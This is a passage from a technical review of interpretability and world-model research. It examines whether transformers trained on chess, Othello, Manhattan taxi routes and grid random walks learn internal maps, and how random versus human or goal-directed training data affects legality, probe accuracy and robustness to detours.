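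Ranking Stöckl's models by the usual language-model measures would have given the wrong order. The models trained on the fewest games improved fastest at predicting the recorded moves but were the worst at continuing a game legally, probably because they saw the same games repeatedly and began to memorize them.

Vaniver worried about moves that never appear in the data, and more games of the same kind would not obviously help with those. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports an extreme test of this problem. When a chess player's king is under attack, which is called check, the player must move the king, capture the attacker or block its path. A model with 9.7 million parameters was trained only on games in which no check ever occurred, about 9 percent of the collection. At the first check in new games, the test compared a legal block with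 a move of the same piece that left the king under attack. The model ranked the block higher in 77 percent of comparisons, whereas ranking moves by how common they were would have favored the block in 56 percent. Training on ordinary positions therefore taught the model something about how to respond to check, even though its training games contained no examples, but it was still far from knowing the rule because it chose wrongly in almost a quarter of comparisons.

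### Sixteen million human games

Karvonen also suspected that the human Othello set was too small, because earlier attempts to find and edit a linear representation of the board in a model trained on it had given poor results. To test this, Karvonen trained two transformers on 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess site, 120 times as many games as in the larger of the two Othello archives. The models predicted the written record of a game one character at a time, so they had to learn the notation as well as the rules. The eight-layer model chose legal moves 99.6 percent of the time, and the 16-layer model 99.8 percent.

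Memorizing whole games can't explain this. Karvonen checked 100 of the games the model played and found that every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn. Linear probes on the larger model's activations correctly identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, against about 75 percent for an untrained network. The probes were nearly as accurate for each kind of piece, so the high score doesn't come mainly from empty squares, which make up at least half of a chessboard. In the championship Othello model, even the more powerful nonlinear probes got 9.4 percent of squares wrong.

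Karvonen then tested whether the model used this board. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move and erased it from the internal board, leaving the written game unchanged. The edit subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the activations. Karvonen sampled five moves from the altered model and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. In the larger model, 92.0 percent were legal. Without the edit, the figure was 40.5 percent, and the model often tried to move the missing piece. The edit also blurred the positions of other pieces. Choosing its strength separately for each position raised the success rate to about 98 percent.

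A transformer trained on human games can therefore learn an accurate linear representation of the board and use it to choose moves. Karvonen trained no model on random chess games, so these results don't show whether random games would have been better. For that comparison, Balogh and Jelasity report legal-move rates of about 95 to 97 percent for chess models trained on 500,000 games, whether random or curated. The rates were above 99.7 percent for models trained on 8 million or more games.

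### What the model learns about the players

The earlier example of experts and novices showed that a model can predict human games better by estimating who is playing. Lichess gives each player an Elo rating, which estimates playing strength from past results. Karvonen trained a linear probe to classify players as rated below 1550 or above 2050, using the model's activations in the middle of a game. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network. Nobody had given the model any ratings, so it must have learned to estimate skill from the moves.

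This estimate of skill affects how the model plays. Against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, the larger model scored 69.6 percent from the normal starting position but only 16.7 percent when the game began with 20 random moves. Some of these positions were no doubt already bad for the model. But the probe classified the players as weak in 99.4 percent of games that began with random moves, and when Karvonen shifted the model's activations toward high skill, its score in such games rose to 43.2 percent. Part of the drop therefore seems to have come from the model predicting a poor player's moves rather than from an inability to find better ones.

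A uniformly random player has no skill to estimate, so no number of uniformly random games could teach a model to estimate skill. This limit comes from choosing moves uniformly, not from generating the games by computer. In the Othello model that Baldwin trained on corner-seeking play, a probe identified the players' favourite corner with 99 percent accuracy. Much of that information is visible on the board, since the discs cluster near the favourite corner. A probe on the model trained on unbiased games reached 93 percent. The six-point difference suggests that the first model had also learned something about the players.

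The skill estimate may also help explain why the board becomes less clear in the later layers of the championship Othello model. In Karvonen's larger chess model, the board is clearest around layer 12 of 16, while the skill estimate is clearest in the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the model first computes the board and the possible moves, and that the skill estimate then influences which move it selects. If the championship Othello model works similarly, the less clear board in its later layers doesn't necessarily mean it had too little training.

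### The championship model on random Othello games

Yuan and Søgaard's comparison doesn't show how a model trained on human Othello games performs on random ones. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* tests this on the model that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. Rohekar and colleagues generated 1,000 random legal sequences, cut them to different lengths, and checked whether the model's next move was legal.

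The model's average of 95 percent legal moves almost exactly matches its accuracy on championship games. Accuracy was below average for sequences of about 10 to 30 moves, including a drop to 88 percent after 15 moves. Rohekar and colleagues suggest that memorized patterns may be enough near the start, when there are few legal moves, and that late in the game most empty squares are legal anyway. Knowledge of the board matters most in the middle of the game. Without a similar breakdown for championship games, though, it is hard to say how much of the weakness comes from the unfamiliar games and how much from the difficulty of middle positions in general.

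They also looked for signs that the model's successes depended on tracking how moves affect one another. They took the last layer's attention as a record of which moves influenced which, and ran statistical tests on pairs of moves to see whether the two were independent once other moves were taken into account. They then computed a score,

R = H_ind − H_dep,

where H_ind is the entropy of the p-values for pairs that the tests judged independent, and H_dep is the same quantity for dependent pairs. If the attention has a real structure, the first group of p-values should be spread evenly and the second bunched near zero, so R should be high. The model chose legal moves more often when R was high. The difference was statistically significant only for sequences of 15 to 22 moves, and it is a correlation, so it supports the idea that the model follows the game without proving it.

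The championship model seems to have done better on random games than Yuan and Søgaard's models, although it learned from fewer games, all of them human. Its error on random games was about 5 percent, and 12 percent after 15 moves. Yuan and Søgaard's models, trained on 200,000 random games, had errors of 13.6 to 21.2 percent. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two teams may have trained for different lengths of time and averaged over different stages of the game. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that human Othello games teach only habits of play.

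### How much of the gap is left

The number of games probably accounts for nearly all of the original gap of 5.16 percentage points. Training on millions of human games brought the error down to 0.2 percent in chess, which has more complicated rules than Othello. With only hundreds of thousands of random Othello games, the error stayed well above that of the championship model. Neither result makes sense if the gap came mainly from the choice between human and random games.

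More of the gap remains unexplained when it is measured as a ratio. An error of 0.2 percent is about 1/25 of 5.17 percent but still 20 times 0.01 percent, and no experiment has shown whether 20 million human Othello games would close the remaining gap. The chess results of Toshniwal and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they would close it everywhere. After training on 200,000 games, their model was still more than three times as likely to predict an illegal move for a piece the player had left alone as for the piece the player chose to move.

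## Manhattan street directions: random walks against shortest routes

Legality error tests one move at a time, so a model can do well on it without tracking the state. In the disc-dropping game that Vafa and colleagues adapted from Connect-4, the state is the number of discs in each of the seven columns, and each column holds up to 1,000. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 doesn't track those numbers, yet its moves are almost always legal.

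The test misses this because very different boards can allow the same next moves. Suppose the first column holds 990 discs on one board and none on another, and every other column is half full on both. All seven columns are open on both boards, so testing a single move can't tell them apart. The shortest sequence that distinguishes them is eleven discs in the first column, which is legal only on the emptier board.

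### Testing whole continuations

Vafa and colleagues describe each world as a finite automaton, which is a fixed list of states with a table of rules for moving between them. For every state and every possible next item, the table gives the next state or marks the item as illegal. In their map of Manhattan, each state is a pair of current corner and destination, so the map's 4,580 corners make about 21 million states.

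Sequences that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations. If the automaton has no redundant states, the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two different states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. The tests check a model against both facts. Because a neural network assigns every item a nonzero probability, the tests count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each item in it a probability above 0.01, and as rejected otherwise.

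Compression precision measures whether the model treats two routes to the same state alike. Suppose one taxi drives north then east, another drives east then north, and both reach the same corner on the way to the same address. Vafa and colleagues draw 30 complete continuations from the model after the first route and check whether it accepts all of them after the second. If it rejects any, the pair scores 0. Compression precision is the average score over many pairs.

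Distinction recall and distinction precision measure whether the model separates different states. Suppose four minimal continuations are legal from corner A but not from corner B, where "minimal" means that only the last turn makes the difference. The model accepts three of them after a route to A, and rejects two of those three after a route to B. It has separated the corners with two of the four, so its distinction recall is 0.50. Distinction precision covers all the minimal continuations that the model accepts after the route to A and rejects after the route to B. If there are five, and only two are actually legal from A and illegal from B, its distinction precision is 0.40.

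The 1/7 model accepts every continuation on every board, so its distinction recall is 0. Its compression precision is 1 because it never treats two sequences differently. A high compression score therefore means little unless the model also scores well on distinction.

### Three ways to cross Manhattan

The taxi data come from public records of New York rides in early 2014. The records include pickup and dropoff points but not the drivers' routes, so Vafa and colleagues generated the turns by computer. Their experiment therefore compares goal-directed routes with random ones, and people chose only the pickup points and destinations.

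Each sequence lists the starting corner, the destination, the turns (in eight compass directions) and an end marker. In the first training set, the turns follow the shortest route between a real pickup and drop-off. For the second set, the researchers imitated traffic by randomly lengthening the streets before finding the shortest route, and repeated this 50 times with different random lengths. For the third, they started at a random corner, chose a random street at every corner for between 3 and 100 items, and listed the corner where the walk ended as the destination.

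| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Model parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Most probable next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current corner | 91% | 92% | 99% |
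| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The models look equally good on ordinary routes. Each produced a valid route for 96 to 99 percent of new pairs of corners, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 percent of the time. The new scores differ sharply between models, and even the random-walk model, which did best, failed the compression test about half the time. That model scored 100 percent when Vafa and colleagues checked only the first turn of each continuation, so its disagreements arose at later turns.

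Task performance and these scores also diverged in large language models. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose statements allowed only one arrangement, but its compression precision was 0.21. Vafa and colleagues did not compare training sets in this test, and they judged acceptance by asking the models whether a statement was possible, so the result is not evidence about the effect of random data.

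### Detours and a reconstructed map

In the detour test, a model generates a route from one intersection to another by choosing its most probable turn. At each step, the researchers have a fixed probability of replacing that choice with a random legal turn that keeps the destination reachable. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
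|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

After a single detour, the shortest-route model usually failed to complete a legal route. Its routes average about 39 turns, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of them should include one, and about a third failed. The model could still have chosen legal turns most of the time after a detour. If every later turn had a 10 percent chance of being illegal, a route with 20 turns left would stay legal only 12 percent of the time.

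Vafa and colleagues also tried a harsher version of the detour test, replacing the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. This made little difference to the two goal-directed models, which were already failing. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93 percent of the time at a 50 percent detour rate, but only 51 percent at a 75 percent detour rate.

They then drew the map implied by each model's routes. They placed the real corners on a blank map and followed 6,400 generated routes, adding the real street wherever a turn was legal. At an illegal turn, they added a false street to a nearby corner, choosing the one that let the rest of the route continue longest. Even for the random-walk model, this map had streets that ran in a different direction from their labels and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they took valid routes and mislabelled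 random turns until the same share of routes contained an error as in the model's output. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's map was incoherent, rather than correct with occasional errors.

### The Othello models again

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello models, one trained on championship games and the other on random games.

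| | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games, no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Valid games, 1% random detours | 66% | 99% |
| Valid games, 10% random detours | 5% | 97% |
| Valid games, 50% random detours | 1% | 99% |

At first sight, 5 percent valid games looks far worse than the championship model's error rate of about 5 percent per move, but the two figures agree. A game counts as valid only if every move is legal. If 95 percent of moves are legal and mistakes are independent, 50 moves in a row are all legal with probability

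0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08,

and 58 moves with probability 0.05. Rohekar and colleagues found that about 95 percent of this model's moves are legal on random games. So 10 percent detours may have done little more than put the model in ordinary random positions, where it makes its usual number of mistakes and a whole game multiplies them. Vafa and colleagues write that the model "fails immediately", but a count of valid games can't show when it failed.

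The perfect score without detours is harder to explain. By the same arithmetic, a model with an error of 5.17 percent on new championship games should complete fewer than one game in 20 without a mistake. The games were probably not independent. A model that always takes its most probable move will play the same game every time it starts from the same position. The taxi models received a different pair of corners for each ride, but Othello has no such prompt, and Vafa and colleagues do not report how they started the games. If they started from the opening position, the 100 percent score comes from a single game counted many times. If they supplied the first move, it comes from at most four games. Strong evidence for a collapse would need a proper baseline, such as games continued from many different championship openings.

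The compression scores of 0.00 and 0.98 also exaggerate the difference. To find two routes to the same board, the researchers simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two games had reached. Random games diverge so quickly that nearly all of these boards must come from the first few moves. The test then checks 30 complete games from each board, or more than 1,500 moves, and gives a score of 0 if the model's predictions for the two routes differ even once. A model whose predictions differed once in 200 moves would almost never pass.

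The cut-off of 0.01 suits random games particularly well. Under uniformly random play, each legal move has a probability of about 0.033 even when there are 30 of them, and illegal moves should have almost none, so few probabilities fall near the cut-off. Human players choose many legal moves about 1 percent of the time each, so a model of human play may give the same move a probability of 0.011 after one sequence and 0.009 after another. As the example of experts and novices showed, even the ideal predictor for human play may make different predictions after two sequences that lead to the same board.

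The championship model is nonetheless much less reliable in unfamiliar games. Over 58 moves, a model with 5 percent valid games makes an illegal move about 5 percent of the time, compared with about 0.05 percent for a model with 97 percent valid games. The difference is a hundredfold, but the re-test has the same problem as the original comparison because it used the same models, one of which learned from almost 180 times as many games as the other.

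### Size, amount and familiar ground

The taxi comparison has a similar problem, because the random-walk set contains almost 40 times as many tokens as the shortest-route set, and its model has about 17 times as many parameters. The model trained on noisy routes makes a better comparison, because it is as large as the random-walk model and had more training in total. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, calculate that it processed 8.4 billion tokens in five passes, against 4.7 billion in one pass for the random-walk model. Yet it did no better than the small shortest-route model on compression or detours.

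The advantage doesn't require a large model either. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a narrow transformer with about 88 million parameters on the same random walks, but for six passes. With random detours at 75 percent of turns, 85 percent of its routes were valid, compared with 74 percent for the original large model. They report a compression precision of 0.65, while Beckmann and colleagues measured 0.52 for the same design, so the longer training may have helped less with compression. Either way, a model trained on random walks did at least as well as the large one, even though it was about as small as the shortest-route model.

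Neither result removes the difference in variety. The random-walk set still has about three times as many different sequences as the noisy set, and Vafa and colleagues did not train a model on a random-walk set cut to 31 million. A set of shortest routes could not be as varied as the random walks, because only about 21 million ordered pairs of corners exist and each pair usually has one shortest route. Random walks also start evenly across the map and go in every direction, whereas a goal-directed route almost never includes a turn away from its destination.

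The test routes resemble the random-walk model's training data. To reach a chosen state, Vafa and colleagues drew the first part of each route by random walk. Such a route can wander in circles, which is common in the random-walk model's training data but unlike anything the shortest-route model has had to continue from. Detours produce the same kind of wandering. The next-turn test, where all three models did equally well, used sequences from each model's own source.

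Distinction recall puts the goal-directed models at a further disadvantage. Suppose a taxi can legally turn north or east, and the shortest route goes north. The ideal predictor for shortest routes gives north a probability of 1 and east 0, so it rules out every continuation that begins with east, even the legal ones. Even a model with a perfect map would have low recall if it predicted only shortest routes, so the scores of 0.20 and 0.24 don't by themselves show that the goal-directed models lacked a map.

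This explanation doesn't account for the low compression scores of 0.10 and 0.05. A model that always took the best route from its current position would continue the same way after either route to a corner, so it would score 1. The unfamiliar beginnings are a plausible cause of the low scores.

The choice of cut-off matters too. The table shows the extreme values that Vafa and colleagues tried.

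| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression precision, cut-off 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Compression precision, cut-off 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall, cut-off 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Distinction recall, cut-off 0.000001 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

At the lowest cut-off, the random-walk model has an almost perfect compression score and the worst recall of the three, because it accepts almost everything. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no model is coherent at any cut-off, which is correct in their strict sense. But the scores are a poor measure of how far a model falls short. If the 30 continuations contain 50 turns each, one disagreement in about 2,200 turns is enough to lower compression precision to 0.50.

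The detour results are the strongest evidence here because they don't depend on a cut-off. With detours at half of all turns, the random-walk model completed 97 percent of its routes validly and the noisy-route model completed none. Size and total training can't explain this gap. Random walks evidently prepared the model for many more situations, but the experiment can't show how much of this came from the number of different walks, their wider coverage, or the reward for predicting every legal turn.

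### Inside the taxi models

A model could fail a behavioural test and still contain a good map, but this is hard to establish from routes alone. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* (2025) argues that anyone who denies that a model has a robust world model must either look inside it or explain why the behavioural tests reveal everything it can do. Beckmann and colleagues looked inside Vafa and colleagues' taxi models.

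Averaging the model's activations for each corner gave every corner its own direction in activation space. In the random-walk model, the closest direction identified the current corner with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of corners. Linear probes also predicted which corner each legal turn would lead to, with 89.2 percent accuracy at corners left out of their training.

To test whether the model uses this information, they edited its representation of a taxi's position when the taxi was one turn from its destination. They subtracted the direction for the real corner and added the direction for another corner, also one turn away but on a different side. The edited model took the correct turn for the new corner in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 0 percent without the edit and 8 percent with random corners. So the model that produced the impossible map of Manhattan also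 contains a good map, which it uses to choose turns.

The model's mistakes seem to come from losing track of the current corner. It represents more than 4,500 corners as directions in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so the directions overlap. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current corner weakens and the signal for a wrong corner can become stronger. The model then proposes a turn that is legal at the wrong corner. States with at least 60 turns taken and 20 still to go made up 0.1 percent of states in ordinary random walks and 5.4 percent in the map-drawing rides, but accounted for 57 percent of the illegal turns.

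This also explains why the control for the reconstructed map was inadequate. The control mislabelled turns at random, which imitates isolated mistakes but not the errors of a model that has a correct map and is wrong about where the taxi is. Those errors cluster in long, difficult rides and look like false streets when drawn at the taxi's real position.

The compression test has a related flaw. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and found that the model correctly identified the shared corner after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination, compression precision was 0.98 for destinations at most four turns away and 0.17 for those more than 60 turns away. The test therefore largely measures whether the model can produce a long continuation without an error. It can also reward a bad model. After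 only 200 training steps, a small model scored 0.40 on compression, although fewer than 2 percent of its rides avoided an illegal turn.

Strengthening the signal for the true corner after every turn raised the large model's compression precision from 0.52 to 0.69 and its success rate with detours from 63 to 72 percent. The model's uncertain representation of its position therefore causes some of the failures, but many remain after this change.

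The same methods support a large difference between the training sets.

| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Corners where the position edit usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next corner read correctly by probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

The first row probably understates how much information about position the goal-directed models contain. In a separate check on the shortest-route model, a trained probe identified the current corner 92.3 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for the method based on averages. But edits along the probe's directions changed the next turn as intended in only 20.5 percent of cases, so the model's turns may not depend on much of the position information that a probe can read. All three models had an internal compass that pointed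 towards the destination and influenced their turns. A compass and some information about common streets could be enough to produce good shortest routes, but would be little help after a detour.

### Random walks on a small grid

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison on a four-by-four grid of points. They gave the points new two-letter names in every sequence, so a model had to work out each grid from the steps so far and couldn't memorize one map, as it could with Manhattan.

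The three models had the same design, with 124 million parameters, and each was trained on a million grids. The first predicted every step of 120-step random walks. The second was given a walk that visited all 16 points exactly once and had to produce a shortest path between two of them. The third started as a copy of the second and was then trained on the same task, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as input.

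The random-walk model transferred well to larger grids, predicting a next step with 98.3 percent accuracy on five-by-five grids. Its accuracy depended on how much of the walk it had received. After two or three steps, its accuracy was perfect and it strongly tended to turn back, the only move certain to lead to a point already named. Accuracy fell to 71 percent at around 11 steps and recovered to more than 96 percent beyond 30, when this tendency had almost vanished. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret this as a switch from a simple habit of turning back to using a map of the grid.

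The second model solved its own task perfectly but failed completely when the given walk had a different length. On the larger grid, it found only 3.6 percent of paths between opposite edges. These paths require four steps in one direction, and its training grids allowed at most three. The third model found 78 percent of these paths. Across all paths, it averaged 42 percent on five-by-five grids and 17 percent on six-by-six grids.

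A linear probe could accurately recover a point's coordinates from the random-walk model by the eighth of its 12 layers. The researchers then erased the activations for all earlier directions, such as "north", just before a chosen layer, and asked the model to complete a loop of 4 to 12 steps. The model almost always failed when they did this before the early layers but always succeeded from the eighth layer on, so by then it must have combined the directions into a position and no longer needed their activations. In the two shortest-path models, accuracy recovered only gradually as the researchers erased directions at later layers. The second of these models also gave nearly identical representations to points that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid, a shortcut that its highly regular training walks may have encouraged.

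This internal evidence fits the taxi results, but the models differed in more than their routes. The random-walk model predicted legal steps, while the shortest-path models planned paths, so their scores on larger grids measure different abilities. The erasure test also used loops for the random-walk model and shortest paths for the others. The random-walk model learned from every step of its sequences, whereas the shortest-path models learned only from their answers, which averaged about four points. The random-walk model had about five times as many predicted steps to learn from as the second model, even after accounting for their two and 12 training passes, respectively.

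The third model's results are a clue to which of these differences might matter. That model was given random walks as input but was never trained to predict them, and it still depended on the individual directions. Perhaps a model needs to predict random steps, not just read them, before it builds a map. But the third model also started with the second model's method, and 20 more passes at a tenth of the original learning rate may not have been enough to replace it.

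## Chess models tested on games unlike their training games

In the taxi and Othello comparisons, the training sets differed in both size and kind, and the test sequences often resembled only one of them. Two chess experiments from 2026 separate some of these differences. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models on random and curated games, then played each one against opponents designed to make it break the rules. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained models only on human games, asked them for the exact position instead of the next move, and tested them on random games. In this section, a move is one turn by one player, so ten turns each make 20 moves.

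### Soundness

A chess model is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that can be continued. A single illegal choice after such a sequence is enough to show that the model isn't sound.

To be sound, a model only has to produce one legal move in each position. Balogh and Jelasity chose this standard partly for theoretical reasons. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that a learner can't in general recover a language exactly from examples alone, even when the language has a very simple structure, but learning to produce only valid sequences is possible under reasonable assumptions. Soundness also depends only on which move the model chooses, so measuring it doesn't require the probability cut-off that strongly affected the taxi scores.

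### Six training sets and four objectives

All 24 models are transformers with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and each was trained for three passes through its training set. The table lists the six training sets and how often models with ordinary next-token training chose a legal move in new games from the same source.

| Training set | Games | Average moves per game | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
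| Random | 500,000 | 97 | 96.34% |
| Random | 2 million | 97 | 99.14% |
| Random | 10 million | 97 | 99.86% |
| High-quality games (Millionbase) | 500,000 | 75 | 96.40% |
| Engine games (Stockfish) | 8 million | 81 | 99.77% |
| Human games (Lichess) | 16 million | 70 | 99.85% |

Balogh and Jelasity trained four models on each set, one for each training objective. The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction.

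The second targets all legal moves at once. The models write a move as two tokens, a starting square and a destination. The target for the first token gives equal probability to every square with a piece that can move, and the target for the second gives equal probability to every legal destination from the chosen square. If a player can move only a king, which has one legal move, or a rook, which has three, the king's move has a target probability of 1/2 and each rook move has 1/6.

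The target is the same whichever move the player made, so the loss no longer rewards predicting strategy. In the earlier example with four legal moves, the loss would now penalize a model for ignoring D, the legal move nobody played. Strategy still affects which positions appear in training, because those come from the recorded games. Two models trained this way, one on random games and one on human games, therefore have different training positions but the same objective. However, someone who knows the rules must write the targets, so we can't use these models to find out what a model would learn from sequences alone.

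The other two objectives each add a linear board probe to one of the first two and train it together with the model. This pushes the model to represent the board in its last layer in a form the probe can read.

Across all four objectives, the models trained on the three largest sets chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time.

### Five opponents

The model played Black and always chose its most probable move. To get 1,000 different games, Balogh and Jelasity started each one with ten moves from the model's own training set. White then followed one of five methods, always playing legally:

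- The look-ahead opponent tries each of its legal moves and finds the illegal reply to which the model would give the most probability. It plays the move that makes this probability highest.
- The board-confusing opponent plays the move after which a probe reads the board least accurately.
- The detour opponent plays the legal move that the model ranks lowest, as in the harsher version of the taxi detour test.
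- The random opponent picks any legal move.
- The cooperative opponent plays the legal move that the model itself ranks highest, so it only corrects White's illegal moves.

The model failed if it chose an illegal move, produced something that wasn't a move, or declared the game over too early. No model was sound. The look-ahead opponent was always the most effective. Balogh and Jelasity also tried a version of it that adds up the probability of all illegal replies. The table gives the share of games in which the models trained on next-token prediction failed.

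| Training set | Random opponent | Look-ahead opponent, all illegal replies |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| Random, 2 million | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 10.7% | 48.1% |

Against the original look-ahead opponent, the model trained on 10 million random games failed in 97 percent of games, and the Lichess model failed in about 39 percent. If mistakes were spread at random, a model that chose legal moves 99.85 percent of the time and made 35 moves per game would fail in about 5 percent of games. The Lichess model failed about eight times as often as that because the look-ahead opponent can steer it toward positions where it is more likely to make mistakes.

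The models trained on large curated sets failed far less than those trained on random games, which seems to reverse the Othello and taxi results. But some of the failures have little to do with the rules of chess.

### Games longer than 150 moves

Balogh and Jelasity removed every game longer than 150 moves from the training sets. Many models, especially those trained on large sets with the all-legal-moves objective, failed almost immediately once a test game passed 150 moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that these models don't use an abstract board that is independent of game length.

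Another possible explanation is how the models encode position in the sequence. The transformers learn a separate code for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the codes for places beyond the 150-move limit. A model could therefore track the board perfectly and still fail at the first untrained code. Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 models of a newer design, LLaMA, which encodes relative distances instead. Some of these could predict legal moves beyond move 150, most clearly those trained on all legal moves. But the LLaMA models were less sound overall and still showed a strong bias toward the limit, so the codes are probably only part of the explanation.

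The limit greatly affects comparisons between objectives. Against the random opponent, the Lichess model failed in 10.7 percent of games after next-token training and in 91.4 percent after training on all legal moves. Illegal moves account for only 15.1 percentage points of the 91.4, and false endings for another 1.6. The remaining failures were probably malformed output after the limit. Training on all legal moves does not teach a model to prefer winning moves, so its games against a random opponent run long.

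The limit also affects the random training sets. Walker and Lyons's full-length random games averaged 328 moves, so the filter probably removed most of them and kept an unusual group that ended early. Any training game still unfinished at move 140 had to end within ten moves, which isn't true of chess in general. This may partly explain why models trained on random games so often marked games as over when they weren't.

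Models trained on random games also learned more about endings by checkmate or stalemate. When a test game ended in one of these ways, the model trained on 10 million random games predicted the end at the right point, and nowhere earlier, in 68 percent of games, compared with 31 percent for the Lichess model and 4 percent for the Millionbase model. In the human data, 70 percent of Lichess games and 94 percent of Millionbase games end by resignation, agreed draw or loss on time, so the end marker often appears in positions where play could continue.

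### Two sets of 500,000 games

The two smallest sets allow a comparison that was missing for Othello, between equal numbers of random and human games. Random games are longer, so the random set has about 29 percent more tokens. Even so, the two next-token models were almost equally accurate on their own kind of game, with 96.34 and 96.40 percent legal moves. When Balogh and Jelasity let the models sample from their four most probable tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, both failed in 99.8 percent of games against the look-ahead opponent.

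Against the random opponent, the random-trained model failed in 95.4 percent of games and the human-trained Millionbase model in 82.3 percent, even though random moves should be familiar to the random-trained model. The random-trained model's games were also longer, averaging 79 moves after the opening, compared with 65 for the Millionbase model. Each model made half of the moves in its games, so the random-trained model failed about once in 41 of its own moves and the Millionbase model about once in 40. The Millionbase model probably failed in fewer games because it could checkmate a random opponent before making a mistake.

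The models also failed in different ways. The random-trained model made an illegal move in 60.9 percent of games and declared a false ending in 25.1 percent, compared with 72.4 and 3.5 percent for the Millionbase model. The random-trained model does better if only illegal moves count, but a game that stops at a false ending cannot produce an illegal move later.

Training on random games has a clearer advantage under the all-legal-moves objective. The random-trained model failed about once in 41 moves against the random opponent, as before, but the Millionbase model now failed about once in 25. Both models had learned from complete lists of legal moves, so the difference can't come from a loss that rewards strategy. The likely reason is that neither player was now trying to win, so the games drifted into positions that strong players avoid. The random-trained model had seen many more of these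 positions in training than the Millionbase model had.

### The Lichess model after random openings

The Lichess model's low failure rate might also depend on the positions being familiar. Balogh and Jelasity tested this by replacing the ten familiar opening moves with 20, 40 or 60 random legal ones. The table shows how often the next-token model failed.

| Opponent | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
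|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Detour | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Board-confusing | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Cooperative | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model hasn't learned the true rules for moving from one position to the next. They think it looked sound because it strongly favours a few good moves, which keeps games close to the ones it was trained on.

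The results with the cooperative opponent don't quite fit this pattern, because the failure rate first fell when the opening became random. After familiar openings, most failures were false endings, which occurred in 21.2 percent of games, while illegal moves occurred in only 3.0 percent. The test counts a predicted resignation as a failure, even though it may be a reasonable forecast for a model of human play.

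The steady rise against the other opponents is good evidence that unfamiliar positions make the model less reliable, but the openings became longer as well as stranger. After a 60-move opening, a game has 90 moves left before the 150-move limit, compared with 140 after a familiar opening. Openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves from real Lichess games would have shown how much of the rise comes from length alone.

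### Did random training do better?

In the look-ahead test, the model trained on 10 million random games failed in 97 percent of games after ten random moves, the kind of opening it was trained on. The Lichess model, trained on human games, failed in 66.7 percent after 20 random moves and in 86.4 percent after 60. The Lichess model therefore failed less often, even though it faced less familiar openings.

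The Lichess set has 16 million games compared with 10 million in the random set, but Lichess games are shorter, so it has only about 18 percent more tokens. The model trained on Stockfish games also failed far less often than the random-game model, even though its training set has a third fewer tokens. The amount of data therefore can't explain why the models trained on curated games did better.

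About half of the random-trained model's failures were false endings, though. False endings occurred in 50.2 percent of its games and illegal moves in 44.5 percent. If false endings don't count, the random-trained model's failure rate is close to the Lichess model's 39 percent after familiar openings and might be well below the Lichess model's rate after random ones. Balogh and Jelasity didn't break down the failures after random openings, so that second comparison is uncertain.

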